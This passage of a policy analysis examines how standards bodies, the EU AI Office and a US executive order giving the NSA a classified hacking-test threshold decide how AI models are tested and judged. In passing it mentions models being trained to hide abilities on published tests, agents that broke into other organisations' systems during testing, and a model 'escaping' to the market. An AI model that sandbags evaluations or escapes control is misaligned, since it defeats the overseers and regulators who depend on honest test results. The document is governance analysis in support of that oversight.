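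A second objection is that engineers end up making value judgements. The Ada Lovelace Institute compares AI with children's booster seats, where people broadly agree on what a safe seat does and how to measure it. The US government's standard for booster seats is over 18,000 words long and specifies the temperature at which testers must wash the dummies' clothes (71 to 82 °C). No comparable standard exists for AI hacking tests. Engineers could write one, but details such as the number of attempts a model gets would affect which models count as dangerous.

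The institute proposes relying on standards for only some of the decisions. In medicine, standards cover many serious matters, but regulators still approve drugs, and courts hear expert witnesses when something goes wrong. For AI, a committee could likewise specify how to calculate an error rate and let ministers or a legislature decide what rate is acceptable.

Paywalls make it harder for outsiders to check whether an audit was any good. ISO's overview of AI testing costs 159 Swiss francs for 34 pages, and readers also need the software-testing standards it builds on. This is a trivial expense for OpenAI but a real one for a journalist or small charity. ISO and the IEC depend partly on sales income. NIST and the international network publish their guidance for free, so governments could avoid the problem by funding the work themselves.

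Defenders of the consensus process reply that its results are widely accepted. SC 42's April 2026 meeting in Singapore was due to include over 250 experts and more than 35 national bodies, including those of the US and China. China isn't a member of the international network, so a Chinese developer has less reason to accept the network's methods. But standards bodies can't remove politics entirely. Abdu and Jacobs quote the White House's 2025 AI Action Plan, which proposes using these bodies to promote American values and "counter authoritarian influence". In 2022, the EU adopted a strategy to reduce foreign influence in European standards bodies.

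Trade is another reason to use them. World trade rules forbid countries from departing from international standards as a way of keeping out imports, so a government that adopts an ISO test is less likely to face a complaint. Developers benefit too, because they could use one set of tests in several markets. This argument is strong for common definitions and report formats but weaker for thresholds, since governments may legitimately disagree about how much risk to accept.

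The third reply, that standards bodies bring technical depth, depends on who joins their committees. A committee can use what companies know without the government having to hire experts. But government institutes and nonprofits such as METR also have much of the best knowledge about testing dangerous abilities, and they have no automatic place in the process.

### Drafts from government testers

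ISO allows one member per country, so a government testing institute can't join directly. It can advise its national standards body or get one of its experts nominated to a working group. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* argues that institutes should contribute in these ways and also write some standards among themselves.

The brief matches different groups of countries to different subjects. A small group of allied governments could move quickly on safety thresholds, where similar attitudes to risk help. A group that included both the US and China might agree on plans for responding to incidents, which could build trust. The full ISO process would suit common vocabulary and other work that benefits from broad participation. The small group could later submit its standards to SC 42. But countries left out of the first stage might regard the result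 as illegitimate, and most institutes would need a wider mandate and more staff.

Singapore is already doing something similar. Its proposal for Part 8 builds on the government's own testing toolkit and a "starter kit" for testing applications. The international network's guidance refers evaluators to the same starter kit for advice on grading and how many trials to run, so Singapore's methods are reaching other countries through both the proposal and the guidance.

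NIST has a more formal scheme. Since March 2025 it has been preparing "zero drafts", which it writes with public input and then proposes to a standards body. A committee that receives a thorough draft can skip much of the early writing, though it may still change the text. The first two subjects were AI testing and public documentation of models and data. In July 2026, 16 months after the project began, NIST had a full draft on documentation but still only an outline on testing.

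Even if NIST had submitted a finished testing draft at the start of December 2026, the shortest ISO path would have taken until about September 2027 and the default one until the end of 2029. NIST says the draft will provide a general framework and won't focus on specific testing methods. The draft may therefore speed up agreement on what testing means without settling how many attempts a model gets.

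Whoever writes the first draft will considerably influence the final text, and government institutes have interests of their own. NIST said in February 2026 that CAISI would use the international network to advocate for US interests as well as good measurement. According to MeriTalk, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress that CAISI should concentrate on standards because they are NIST's strength. But a centre that stopped testing models would soon know less about how to test them, and its drafts would probably get worse.

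Standards bodies can also publish provisional rules. ISO issues a technical specification when a subject is still developing or when its members can't yet agree on a full standard. All the parts of the testing series described above are technical specifications, including Part 8, which Singapore's announcement calls an international standard. ISO put the final draft of Part 2 to an eight-week vote in June 2025 and had published the specification by November. This lighter procedure shortens the voting but not the time experts need to reach agreement.

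Private consortia have offered a faster way to set standards since around the 1980s. Abdu and Jacobs explain that these small groups of firms saved time by skipping wider deliberation and serving a narrower set of interests. That trade-off may be acceptable for a plug or a file format, but for a test of dangerous abilities it would bring back the problem of companies writing the rules by which others judge them.

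A provisional rule could be much more modest and still help. An institute could publish a protocol with a version number and an expiry date. It could, for example, recommend that evaluators report hacking scores after one attempt and after ten. If the tasks leaked or became too easy for the models, the institute would replace the tasks and keep the reporting rule. With this rule, the supervisor and the developer in the earlier example would both have reported 38 and 66, and could then have argued about which figure should trigger action.

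## How does the European Union divide inspection from standard-setting?

If the European Union's AI Office disagrees with a developer about whether 38 or 66 flags is the right figure, it can demand the developer's records and test the model itself. The Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, which can then order changes and fine the developer. These powers come from the AI Act, a 2024 law that the EU amended in July 2026, and took effect on 2 August 2026. The Act also gives the Commission several ways to write measurement rules. So far, the Commission has written detailed rules about access to models and almost none about how to test them.

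### Which models get the closest scrutiny

All developers of general-purpose models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. If a model poses "systemic risk", its developer must also evaluate it, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists the dangers the Commission has in mind, including cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents.

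A model belongs to this stricter class if it has "high impact capabilities". According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, the law presumes that it does if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. The Commission can also add a model trained with less computation, on its own initiative or after a warning from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office. Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria, such as the model's size, number of users and benchmark results. The European Commission says autonomy and tool use can be decisive for models that power agents.

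A threshold based on training compute is easy to check but only a rough guide to danger. It does not count the computing power a model uses while working on a task, which substantially changed scores in McFadyen and colleagues' experiments.

The legislature set the threshold at 10²⁵, but the Commission can now change it. Article 51 requires the Commission to update the threshold and add benchmarks and indicators as the technology develops, using delegated acts, which are rules it writes under authority from the legislature. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the July amendments by the European Parliament and the Council of the European Union, gives either institution three months to block such an act, and either can extend that period by another three. The Commission says the threshold is under review.

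The Commission could therefore already write part of a measurement standard. It could, for instance, name a set of 100 hacking tasks and treat a model that solves 40 of them within ten attempts each as having high-impact capabilities. But this threshold would only determine which developers have the heavier duties, not how they should test their own models or what they should do with one that solves 66 of the tasks.

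Developers can contest a model's classification by arguing that it poses no systemic risk despite being above the threshold. If the Commission has classified a model by decision, its developer can later ask for a reassessment.

### What inspectors can demand

Inspection usually starts with documents. Article 91 lets the Commission request a developer's technical documentation and any other information it needs to check compliance. The scientific panel can ask the Commission to make such a request on the panel's behalf. A developer that ignores the request or gives misleading answers can face a fine (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*).

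The AI Office can evaluate the model itself if the documents don't show whether the developer has complied, or to investigate a systemic risk, in particular after an alert from the panel. According to the European Commission's *Article 92*, the office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. The office may also hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer about its internal tests and safeguards before asking for access.

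*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) describes what that access can include. Testers can get the model's weights (the numbers learned in training that make up the model), its source code and the machines that host it. They can inspect and change the system's state while interacting with it. The European Commission can demand every level of access that the developer gives its own employees, and more. Testers could therefore work with a version that doesn't refuse harmful requests, or give the model extra training to bring out hidden abilities.

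The Commission can also set a minimum speed for the connection. Running 100 hacking tasks ten times each takes up to 2.5 billion tokens if each attempt has a budget of 2.5 million. To finish in two weeks, testers would need about 2,100 tokens a second. With a budget of 50 million tokens per attempt, they would need about 41,000 tokens a second. A developer could force testers to use the smaller budget by offering full access over a slow connection, so the regulation forbids technical constraints that materially impede an appropriate evaluation.

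Testers may want to hide their tasks from the developer because it could train its next model on them. The Commission can therefore require the developer to switch off logs that would record the testers' work, to the extent needed to protect the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality. This is sensible, but it can leave the developer without its own record of what the testers did.

The Commission can appoint outside experts to run the evaluation. It can choose them through an open call, from a standing list or by public procurement, or appoint members of the scientific panel directly. In judging independence, it must consider shared ownership, management, staff or resources, earlier appointments by the Commission, and contracts with any developer over at least the previous 12 months. None of these automatically disqualifies an expert. The Commission would have to decide, for example, whether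 free use of models counts against METR. A strict answer might leave few candidates, because the pool of qualified independent evaluators is small, according to Christoph.

The regulation does not specify how many attempts testers should allow, what token budget to use, how to grade the answers or what score should cause concern. The Commission could arguably have included such rules, because Article 92 requires it to set "the detailed arrangements and the conditions for the evaluations". Instead, it will set the conditions of access case by case and leave the rest of the protocol to whoever runs the test.

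The Commission also has no express power to enter a developer's offices to examine a model. In 2025, JD Supra's *The EU AI Act* contrasted this with the EU's laws on digital markets and online platforms, which allow interviews and inspections. The July amendments let the AI Office enter premises, copy records and question staff, but only when it is supervising AI systems, a term that covers finished products such as chatbots. The office supervises many systems whose maker also built the underlying model, and inspecting a chatbot might well uncover evidence about the model. But the premises must be in the EU, and the leading American developers do much of their research elsewhere.

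### Who decides how to test

Article 55 requires developers to evaluate models with systemic risk using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". The EU passed this in 2024, before anyone had standardised a protocol for dangerous capabilities, and the main standards bodies still haven't published one.

A harmonised standard, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, would give developers the most legal certainty, because those who follow it are presumed to comply with the duties it covers. But the overdue European standards don't cover these models.

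Until there is such a standard, developers can rely on the EU's voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. Independent experts drafted the code through a process the AI Office organised. The signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Signatories must submit their safety frameworks and model reports, according to the European Commission. The code calls for evaluations that are at least state of the art, but each signatory still chooses its own tasks, number of attempts and thresholds.

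The preamble to the July amendments says codes have limited legal effect and do not grant a presumption of conformity, although CSET describes signing the code as earning one. A signatory can cite the code as evidence of compliance, but the Commission doesn't have to accept that the signatory complies.

A developer that hasn't signed must show that it complies in some other adequate way. Christoph names Meta as the most prominent developer that hasn't signed, and reports that the Commission, in its guidelines, promises signatories more trust and warns other developers to expect more information requests. The Commission can therefore use its inspection powers to push developers towards a formally voluntary standard.

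The July amendments took one rule-making power away from the Commission. Previously, it could formally approve a code and give it "general validity" across the EU, which might have applied it to developers that refused to sign. Now it can only publish an assessment of whether the code is adequate. The European Parliament and the Council of the European Union explained that the Commission should impose uniform conditions only where strictly necessary.

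The Commission has two fallback powers. Article 56(9) allows it to write common rules for general-purpose models if the AI Office finds the code of practice inadequate. Article 41 allows it to write "common specifications", which carry the same presumption of conformity as a harmonised standard. It must first ask the standards bodies for a standard and then find that they have refused, missed the deadline or delivered something unsuitable. National representatives vote on both kinds of rule, so the Commission can't act alone. Using Article 56(9) would also be embarrassing for the Commission, because it judged the code adequate in 2025.

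Issuing guidance would be much easier. The European Commission says in its *General FAQ* that the AI Office will review the code at least every two years and may issue guidance to clarify the code's concepts. The office could say, for example, that a state-of-the-art hacking test reports results after one attempt and after ten. Such guidance wouldn't be binding, but it would make it hard for a developer to defend reporting only one of those results.

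### From an alert to a fine

Suppose a developer that has signed the code sells a new model in Europe. The developer's safety framework requires extra safeguards at 40 flags out of 100, and the developer reports 38, with one attempt per task. The scientific panel then sees evidence that criminals are using the model to break into hospital networks. Under Article 90, the panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert", a reasoned warning that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. The Act sets no minimum test score for an alert, and the office may decide not to act on it.

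In this case it does act, first asking for the developer's test records. It finds them accurate and decides to investigate the risk itself. The Commission orders access and appoints two experts. The developer objects that one of them worked for a rival eight months ago. The Commission considers the objection but keeps the expert. The experts allow ten attempts per task and count 66 flags.

Article 93 lets the Commission request safeguards when an evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk. The score of 66 is well above the developer's threshold of 40, but the developer wrote that threshold for tests with one attempt. The developer will say that the model scores 38 on the single-attempt test it promised to use. The Commission can answer that real attackers retry, but neither the Act nor the code specifies which score counts.

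The Commission could try to fine the developer immediately for inadequate testing. It would then have to show that one attempt fell short of the state of the art, although nobody had said so in writing. The developer might win, because EU courts apply a principle of legal certainty, which resembles the American requirement of fair notice.

The Commission would be safer requesting the extra safeguards first. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it for that under Article 101. The developer could still argue that the concern was not serious and substantiated, but it could no longer say that it didn't know what the Commission wanted. An inspector can therefore enforce findings against individual developers without a general measurement standard. However, other developers will learn little about how many attempts to allow unless the Commission publishes its reasons.

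The developer could also avoid the dispute by offering commitments, such as limiting who can use the model for hacking. Christoph explains that the Commission can make these commitments legally binding and close the matter. That might be the quickest way to protect hospitals, but it would not settle the measurement question.

| Step | Who settles the measurement question | What the developer can contest |
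|---|---|---|
| Classification | The legislature set 10²⁵, and the Commission can change it | Whether its model poses systemic risk |
| Alert | The scientific panel decides what evidence is enough | Little, until the Commission acts on the alert |
| Access | The Commission sets the tools, speed and conditions | The decision, in court, and the experts' independence, in writing |
| Test | The AI Office or its experts choose the tasks, attempts and budget | The method, once the Commission relies on the result |
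| Safeguards | The Commission judges whether 66 flags is a serious concern | How the Commission interprets the result |
| Fine | The Commission decides, and the EU's courts can review it | The preliminary findings, and then the fine in court |

Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings. The developer then has at least 21 days to reply in no more than 50 pages, plus any evidence attached as annexes. It may see the documents cited in the findings, and its outside lawyers and technical experts can usually see more of the file. None of them can see the internal documents of the Commission or the scientific panel, and the regulation has no rule on whether the testers' logs count as internal. If the Commission has also made the developer switch off its own logs, the developer may struggle to check how the testers got from 38 to 66. The Commission could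 avoid this by citing the full test record in its findings, which would entitle the developer to see all but the confidential passages.

The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million for companies with turnover below €500 million. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, 3% would be more than €9 billion, according to Christoph. The EU's courts can cancel, reduce or increase the fine, but they usually check complex technical judgements mainly for clear errors. A developer may therefore find it easier to challenge the size of the fine than the choice of ten attempts.

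The Commission has five years to impose a fine, and each new request for information restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years (longer if the case is in court). By the time a fine is imposed, the developer might have replaced the model several times. In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before formal proceedings begin. But it needs preliminary evidence of an infringement as well as a risk of serious damage. A dangerous test score doesn't by itself show that the developer broke the law, so even an emergency order may depend on what the testing rules required.

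### The first four months

The AI Office had planned a gentler start. WSGR Data Advisor, a blog by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, reports that the office called "technical compliance dialogues" its preferred first tool. It also notes that models on the market before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply.

Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, three weeks after its powers took effect. Although the requests were titled "Simple request for information", Article 91, which covers models, has no exception allowing providers to decline them. Makers of AI systems, by contrast, can decline to answer a simple request.

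Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests. The Commission sent one set, about security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release, to developers of some of the most advanced models. It sent the other to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data.

The focus then shifted to the summer's testing accidents, in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems. On 11 September a Commission spokesman said it was "high time" for developers to get their advanced models under control, according to KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). He added that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases.

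On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic more detailed questions. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that the companies had reported incidents but that the Commission had learned of some from the press and lacked an overall picture, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe.

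Virkkunen also said the AI Act obliges developers of very capable models to have outside experts test them. Article 55 of the Act doesn't mention outside experts; that requirement comes from the voluntary code, which allows exceptions. If the Commission enforces the Act as Virkkunen reads it, part of the code will become binding in practice without a vote.

The Commission received both companies' replies on 24 November and was still studying them in early December. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages des agents* reports that Bloomberg expected formal proceedings that month or in January. The Commission had not imposed any fines.

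The companies may argue that the Act doesn't apply to models they are still testing. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that some lawyers take this view. It also quotes a Commission official who said that the rules don't apply during testing, but do if a model escapes and affects the EU market. But Article 55 requires developers to assess risks that may stem from a model's development, which seems to cover at least some of what happens before release. If the Act applies only once a model reaches the market or escapes, the AI Office can't insist on testing it beforehand, when a finding would be most useful.

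Testing will also require people and equipment. The Commission is building its own secure environments for examining advanced models, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), and has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support evaluations. But Christoph wrote in May that the unit for models with systemic risk was small. He cited a report by the organisation Pour Demain recommending at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

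The July amendments provide for "adequate resources" for the AI Office without giving a figure, and they make it responsible for more AI products. With too few testers, the office would have to rely on developers' own results, as it largely does now. Access to models has also been slow to arrive, as Euronews reported in *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026).

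### A taskforce to write the tests

In 2024, Paskov and colleagues proposed an EU taskforce of independent researchers that would take over writing evaluation standards and update them about once a year. The taskforce would also audit tests run by the AI Office, developers and outside evaluators.

The taskforce's standards would address whether results are valid. They would also make tests reproducible, so that another team could repeat a test and get consistent results, and portable, so that the team could run the same test on different equipment. In the example, both sides would have to disclose their prompts, tools and number of attempts. Anyone with suitable access could then confirm both results.

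Developers would have to provide versions of their models without safeguards, other models from the same family, and information about training data. They would also document how long they spent on each evaluation and how they tried to draw out the model's abilities. Researchers could work in secure rooms on a developer's premises to limit leaks of trade secrets. Hungary has since proposed a similar idea, which is to place EU safety teams inside the leading laboratories.

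The taskforce could be part of the scientific panel, which the Act already asks to help develop evaluation methods. Its members would then have to be independent of the industry. It could instead be part of the Advisory Forum, a consultative body that admits companies and has permanent members from the European standards bodies. The forum might attract people with more practical knowledge and pass their work on to ISO more easily, but it would also give developers a say in the tests the Commission uses to judge them.

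The panel is probably the better choice, but the same group could write a standard, raise an alert about a model and supply the experts who test it. Members who had warned that a model was dangerous might find it hard to write or run a test impartially. The panel could reduce this risk by using different people for each task and by settling the test protocol before anyone sees a score.

Paskov and colleagues also worry that salaries would be too low to attract good researchers, and that bureaucracy would keep the taskforce from updating its standards quickly enough. Extra procedures could discourage new evaluators, and a published standard might make people think somebody has the risks under control. These are good reasons to start with reporting rules and leave the choice of tasks more open.

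### One institution with most of the roles

Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’* that the AI Office is enforcing against "definitions it has little power over". This fairly describes the office's work so far, because developers still define in their own frameworks what counts as an adequate test and a dangerous score. But the argument understates the office's legal position, since the Commission can change the criteria for systemic risk, issue guidance on the code and, if certain conditions are met, replace the code with binding rules.

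Martino Lena proposes a public taxonomy that would make developers' safety decisions visible, such as what they count as a conclusive evaluation and when they stop testing. It wouldn't dictate those decisions. The taxonomy would help the AI Office compare companies and would be easier to introduce than a common test. But a developer could openly declare that it allows one attempt per task and keep doing so.

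The Commission therefore inspects models, enforces the rules and may also write many of them. It already combines similar roles in competition law, subject to court review. This is useful in practice because testers who find that a single attempt misses a serious ability can quickly help change the guidance. The danger is that the Commission could choose a protocol after deciding it dislikes a model, and then judge whether its own choice was fair.

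The Commission can also extend its own powers, as the rules on interim measures show. The Act's articles on general-purpose models don't mention such measures, but the Commission introduced them in the implementing regulation it wrote to set out the details of evaluations and fines. National representatives supported the regulation in a committee, but a developer whose model the Commission blocks might well argue in court that only the legislature could grant this power.

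In measurement, the more immediate problem is that the Commission has used too little of its authority. Publishing a basic protocol before its first evaluation would give developers notice and make it harder for the Commission to adjust the test to fit a suspicion. The next review of the code, due by about mid-2027, is an obvious opportunity, but the Commission could issue guidance sooner. Otherwise, a court may set the first detailed EU rule on how many attempts a model gets, after the model in the case has gone out of use.

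## What changes when a security agency sets the threshold in secret?

The European Commission hasn't said how many attempts an AI model should get in a fair hacking test. The US government may well have decided, but its answer is classified. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which directs security officials to build a classified test of AI models' hacking ability and set the threshold for it. The National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign communications intelligence and protects the government's most sensitive networks, makes the final decision on which models meet that threshold.

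### Section 3 of the order

Section 3 of the order gave three departments 60 days to "develop and maintain a classified benchmarking process" for advanced cyber capabilities. They were the Treasury, the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department) acting through the NSA, and Homeland Security acting through its cybersecurity agency, CISA. They also had to determine the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The order then gave "such a determination" to the NSA's director.

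Readers disagree about how much power that phrase confers. The law firm Wiley's *New AI Executive Order Addresses Frontier Models and Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities* (2026) says the departments set the threshold and the director applies it to individual models. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) says the director does both, with no outside check to catch errors. The Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) says the director also decides when to share assessments with developers. On any of these readings, the NSA helps write the test and then decides which models meet the threshold.

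The civilian measurement agency has a much smaller part. The departments had to consult NIST, which houses CAISI, while they designed the test, but the director doesn't have to consult NIST about a determination. CAISI had been the industry's main contact in government and had completed more than 40 pre-release model evaluations, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests*. Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role in voluntary AI* (2026) noted that the spy agencies and the Commerce Department had reportedly disagreed in May over who should do this work.

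Developers can ask whether a model they are building is covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and help choose the "trusted partners" that get early access. The government's 30 days come before the partners' access, so if the partners then have the model for two weeks, government testing could start 44 days before public release. The UK institute's deepest tests took several weeks, which suggests that 30 days allows one thorough round of testing and little time to repeat it.

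Trump rejected an earlier draft, which had a 90-day window, hours before a planned signing. His AI adviser David Sacks welcomed the shorter period because companies could comply without delaying releases, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026).

The section ends by ruling out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", so a developer can refuse access. But as Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute pointed out, the developer can't refuse the designation, because the NSA makes it using a test the developer can't see.

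The test covers only hacking, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but is poor at breaking into networks would not be covered.

### After the August deadline

The White House said it had finished the framework for developers on time. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August, officials reviewed it with a larger group that included Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*.

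The order classifies the test but not the framework, which sets the terms on which developers hand over their models. The White House still decided to withhold the framework and give details only to participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

Some details have leaked. Blaze Media's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026) relays an Axios account in which the government reviews models in secure environments and the developer's employees can make only limited use of them for those 30 days. If that is right, taking part could slow developers' research even when the release date doesn't move, because they use their unreleased models for that research.

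The White House also told developers in early August that the programme would leave out open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. The National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, called open source a "vital" part of American AI the same day, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026). The exemption is hard to justify on security grounds, because a company can withdraw a closed model that turns out to be dangerous but can't recall downloaded copies of an open-weight one.

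A month passed before any developer said publicly that it had taken part. In late August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said the agency wanted "access to all the models" but didn't name any companies, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026). In early September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company had submitted Astra and called the process "productive". Neither the government nor the companies have to publish results or even confirm that a review happened, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* explains.

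Outsiders have learned little about the framework. Protect Democracy sued for the records and received 132 pages, but *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that they revealed the framework only "very partly". It was still unpublished in mid-October, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, could not determine whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The answer matters a great deal to UK AISI because it depends on American companies' voluntary cooperation.

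### Reasons for secrecy

One practical reason for secrecy is that a developer trying to avoid the designation could train its model to fail published tasks while keeping the underlying ability.

Hacking tests can also contain dangerous information. A realistic test might use unpatched software flaws, and publishing it would help attackers. *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (Hickok, 2026) criticizes the order but accepts that classification stops adversaries from working out which exploits the government can detect. Semafor's *View* adds that early knowledge of new models could help the US in its own cyber operations, which it would want to keep private anyway.

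The NSA's staff also know what a serious attack looks like. They have reportedly used Anthropic's Mythos to test the defences of American military networks and to assess the model's ability to find weaknesses in those of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. But this work gives the agency an interest in where the threshold is set. It wants advanced models for its own operations, and a low threshold would bring more of them within the scheme. Nothing public suggests that the NSA has set the threshold with this in mind, but because the threshold is classified, outsiders could not tell if it had.

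These arguments are strong for keeping the tasks secret but much weaker for the number of attempts, the token budget and the rule for close results, because learning that the NSA allows ten attempts does not help an attacker break into a network. A rival government might learn from a published threshold what Washington considers dangerous, but developers' own safety frameworks already describe such levels in general terms.

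### What developers and outsiders cannot check

Suppose the NSA counts 66 flags where a developer counted 38, and tells the developer only that the model is covered. The developer can't tell whether the NSA found an ability the developer had missed or just counted differently, so it doesn't know whether to improve its safeguards or dispute the result.

A developer would also have trouble disputing a designation. The order doesn't define "advanced cyber capabilities", sets no deadline for an answer and provides for sharing the assessments with developers only "as appropriate". The law firm Wilson Sonsini concludes that developers have limited ability to challenge a designation, and the order states that it creates no rights anyone can enforce in court. Ropes & Gray, another law firm, adds that the criteria will not go through the public comment that usually accompanies federal standard-setting.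 It also expects that foreign developers may hesitate to submit a model to an American intelligence agency.

Large developers will gradually learn something about a secret threshold from which of their models the agency designates. If the NSA designates a model that scores 45 on a company's own test but not one that scores 35, the company can guess roughly where the threshold is. A start-up with one model can't make this comparison. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), 28 groups, including Public Citizen and the free-market R Street Institute, warned that sharing the framework only with the largest companies could entrench them.

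Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. OpenAI could find the faulty grading in SWE-bench Verified only because its engineers could read the tests. If the NSA's test marked valid but unexpected attacks as failures, dangerous models would score too low, and only people with clearance could notice the error. Hickok points out that the order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes.

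### Does the voluntary scheme act as a licence?

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the government now in effect licenses AI models. The export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable came on 12 June, ten days after the order. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited its release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had called the arrangement a de facto preapproval regime in June, though the foundation is well to the right of the Center for American Progress.

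All of this happened before the framework was finished. The government stopped Anthropic with export controls, a separate power that the order's no-licensing clause doesn't affect. Neither case shows that officials have used a designation to block a model. But Wilson Sonsini considers a covered model "a strong candidate" for export controls, so developers have good reason to treat a designation as a warning.

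Just Security expects courts to strike down any permit scheme that lacks a basis in statute. But courts can do so only if a company sues, and OpenAI had just watched a rival lose its products for 19 days, by De Mooy's count in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026). For OpenAI, complying for two weeks was probably less of a burden than going to court.

An informal licence can be worse for a developer than a formal one, which would normally come with published criteria, a deadline and a right of appeal. Saif Khan, a technology adviser in the Biden administration, called the June approvals an "almost vibes-based system", as quoted by PYMNTS.

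### The American AI Security Act

Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced a bill on 10 November that would make reviews mandatory and have a civilian department write the rules. The table compares the two schemes, using MeriTalk's account of the bill.

| | Executive order | American AI Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the rules | The Treasury, the NSA and CISA, in a classified process | The Commerce Department, by regulation, in coordination with the NSA and others |
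| Who decides or reviews | The NSA's director decides which models are covered | The NSA reviews covered models |
| Must developers take part? | No | Yes, before release and after substantial changes |
| Dangers covered | Hacking | Hacking and chemical, biological and radiological weapons |
| Time allowed | Up to 30 days | 30 days, with a possible extension of 30 more |
| Effect of a bad result | None stated | The developer must generally follow the NSA's recommendations before deploying |
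| If the government is late | Not stated | The developer may deploy |

The bill would separate standard-setting from inspection more clearly than the order does. US agencies normally have to publish draft regulations and consider comments, so developers could object to a rule before the NSA applied it to them. Developers would also have to tell the NSA about their training, safety tests and deployment plans, which could help its testers understand why their scores differ from the developer's.

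How much this helps depends on what the Commerce Department puts in the regulations. If the department specified only which models need a review, the NSA could still choose the number of attempts in secret, and its recommendations would be close to binding. The bill would then give the NSA more power over releases than it has under the order. If the department also fixed the test protocol in the regulations, the NSA would have to explain its findings in terms that developers already knew.

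The deadline protects developers from indefinite reviews, but an understaffed NSA could run out of time and let a dangerous model through. A developer might also benefit from answering questions slowly, unless the regulations paused the deadline while the NSA waited for answers.

Gottheimer argues that outside testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. That is a fair objection to relying on them alone, though the government could grant more of them clearances. The bill had gone to two House committees by mid-November.

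### Public methods and cleared reviewers

Officials can publish a threshold and keep their assessment methods secret. De Mooy explains that US export rules have for decades specified the encryption key lengths and hardware speeds that make a product subject to export controls, while the government has kept its assessment methods classified. An equivalent AI rule could cover any model that solves 40 of 100 hidden hacking tasks, with ten attempts at each and a stated token budget. Developers could build a practice test with the same conditions and estimate their result before asking the NSA.

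De Mooy would also accept a public screen based on training compute, which developers know in advance. Such a screen is easier to evade because later training can add abilities without much computation. She would therefore combine it with tests of dangerous capabilities.

To keep the tasks hidden, the NSA would need its own secure machines or a steady supply of new tasks. It could publish old tasks once software makers had fixed the software flaws they involve, which would let outsiders look for grading errors.

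The government could improve its review procedure without exposing any test tasks. De Mooy proposes that a model go ahead when the review period ends unless the government invokes a specific legal power, that developers receive written reasons and can appeal to another authority, and that the public see yearly figures on how many models the government reviewed and what the outcomes were.

The NSA can evidently write public guidance with civilians. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that in October the NSA joined CISA and CAISSI in publishing ten voluntary practices for incidents in which AI agents break the rules of a training run or test. A natural next step would be to publish a test protocol with the tasks left out.

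For the parts that have to stay secret, the Federation of American Scientists recommends outside assessors from federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. These centres already have secure facilities and experience with AI and cybersecurity, and they don't take money from the developers they would assess. The NSA and other agencies would still make the final decision, and the extra step would take some time.

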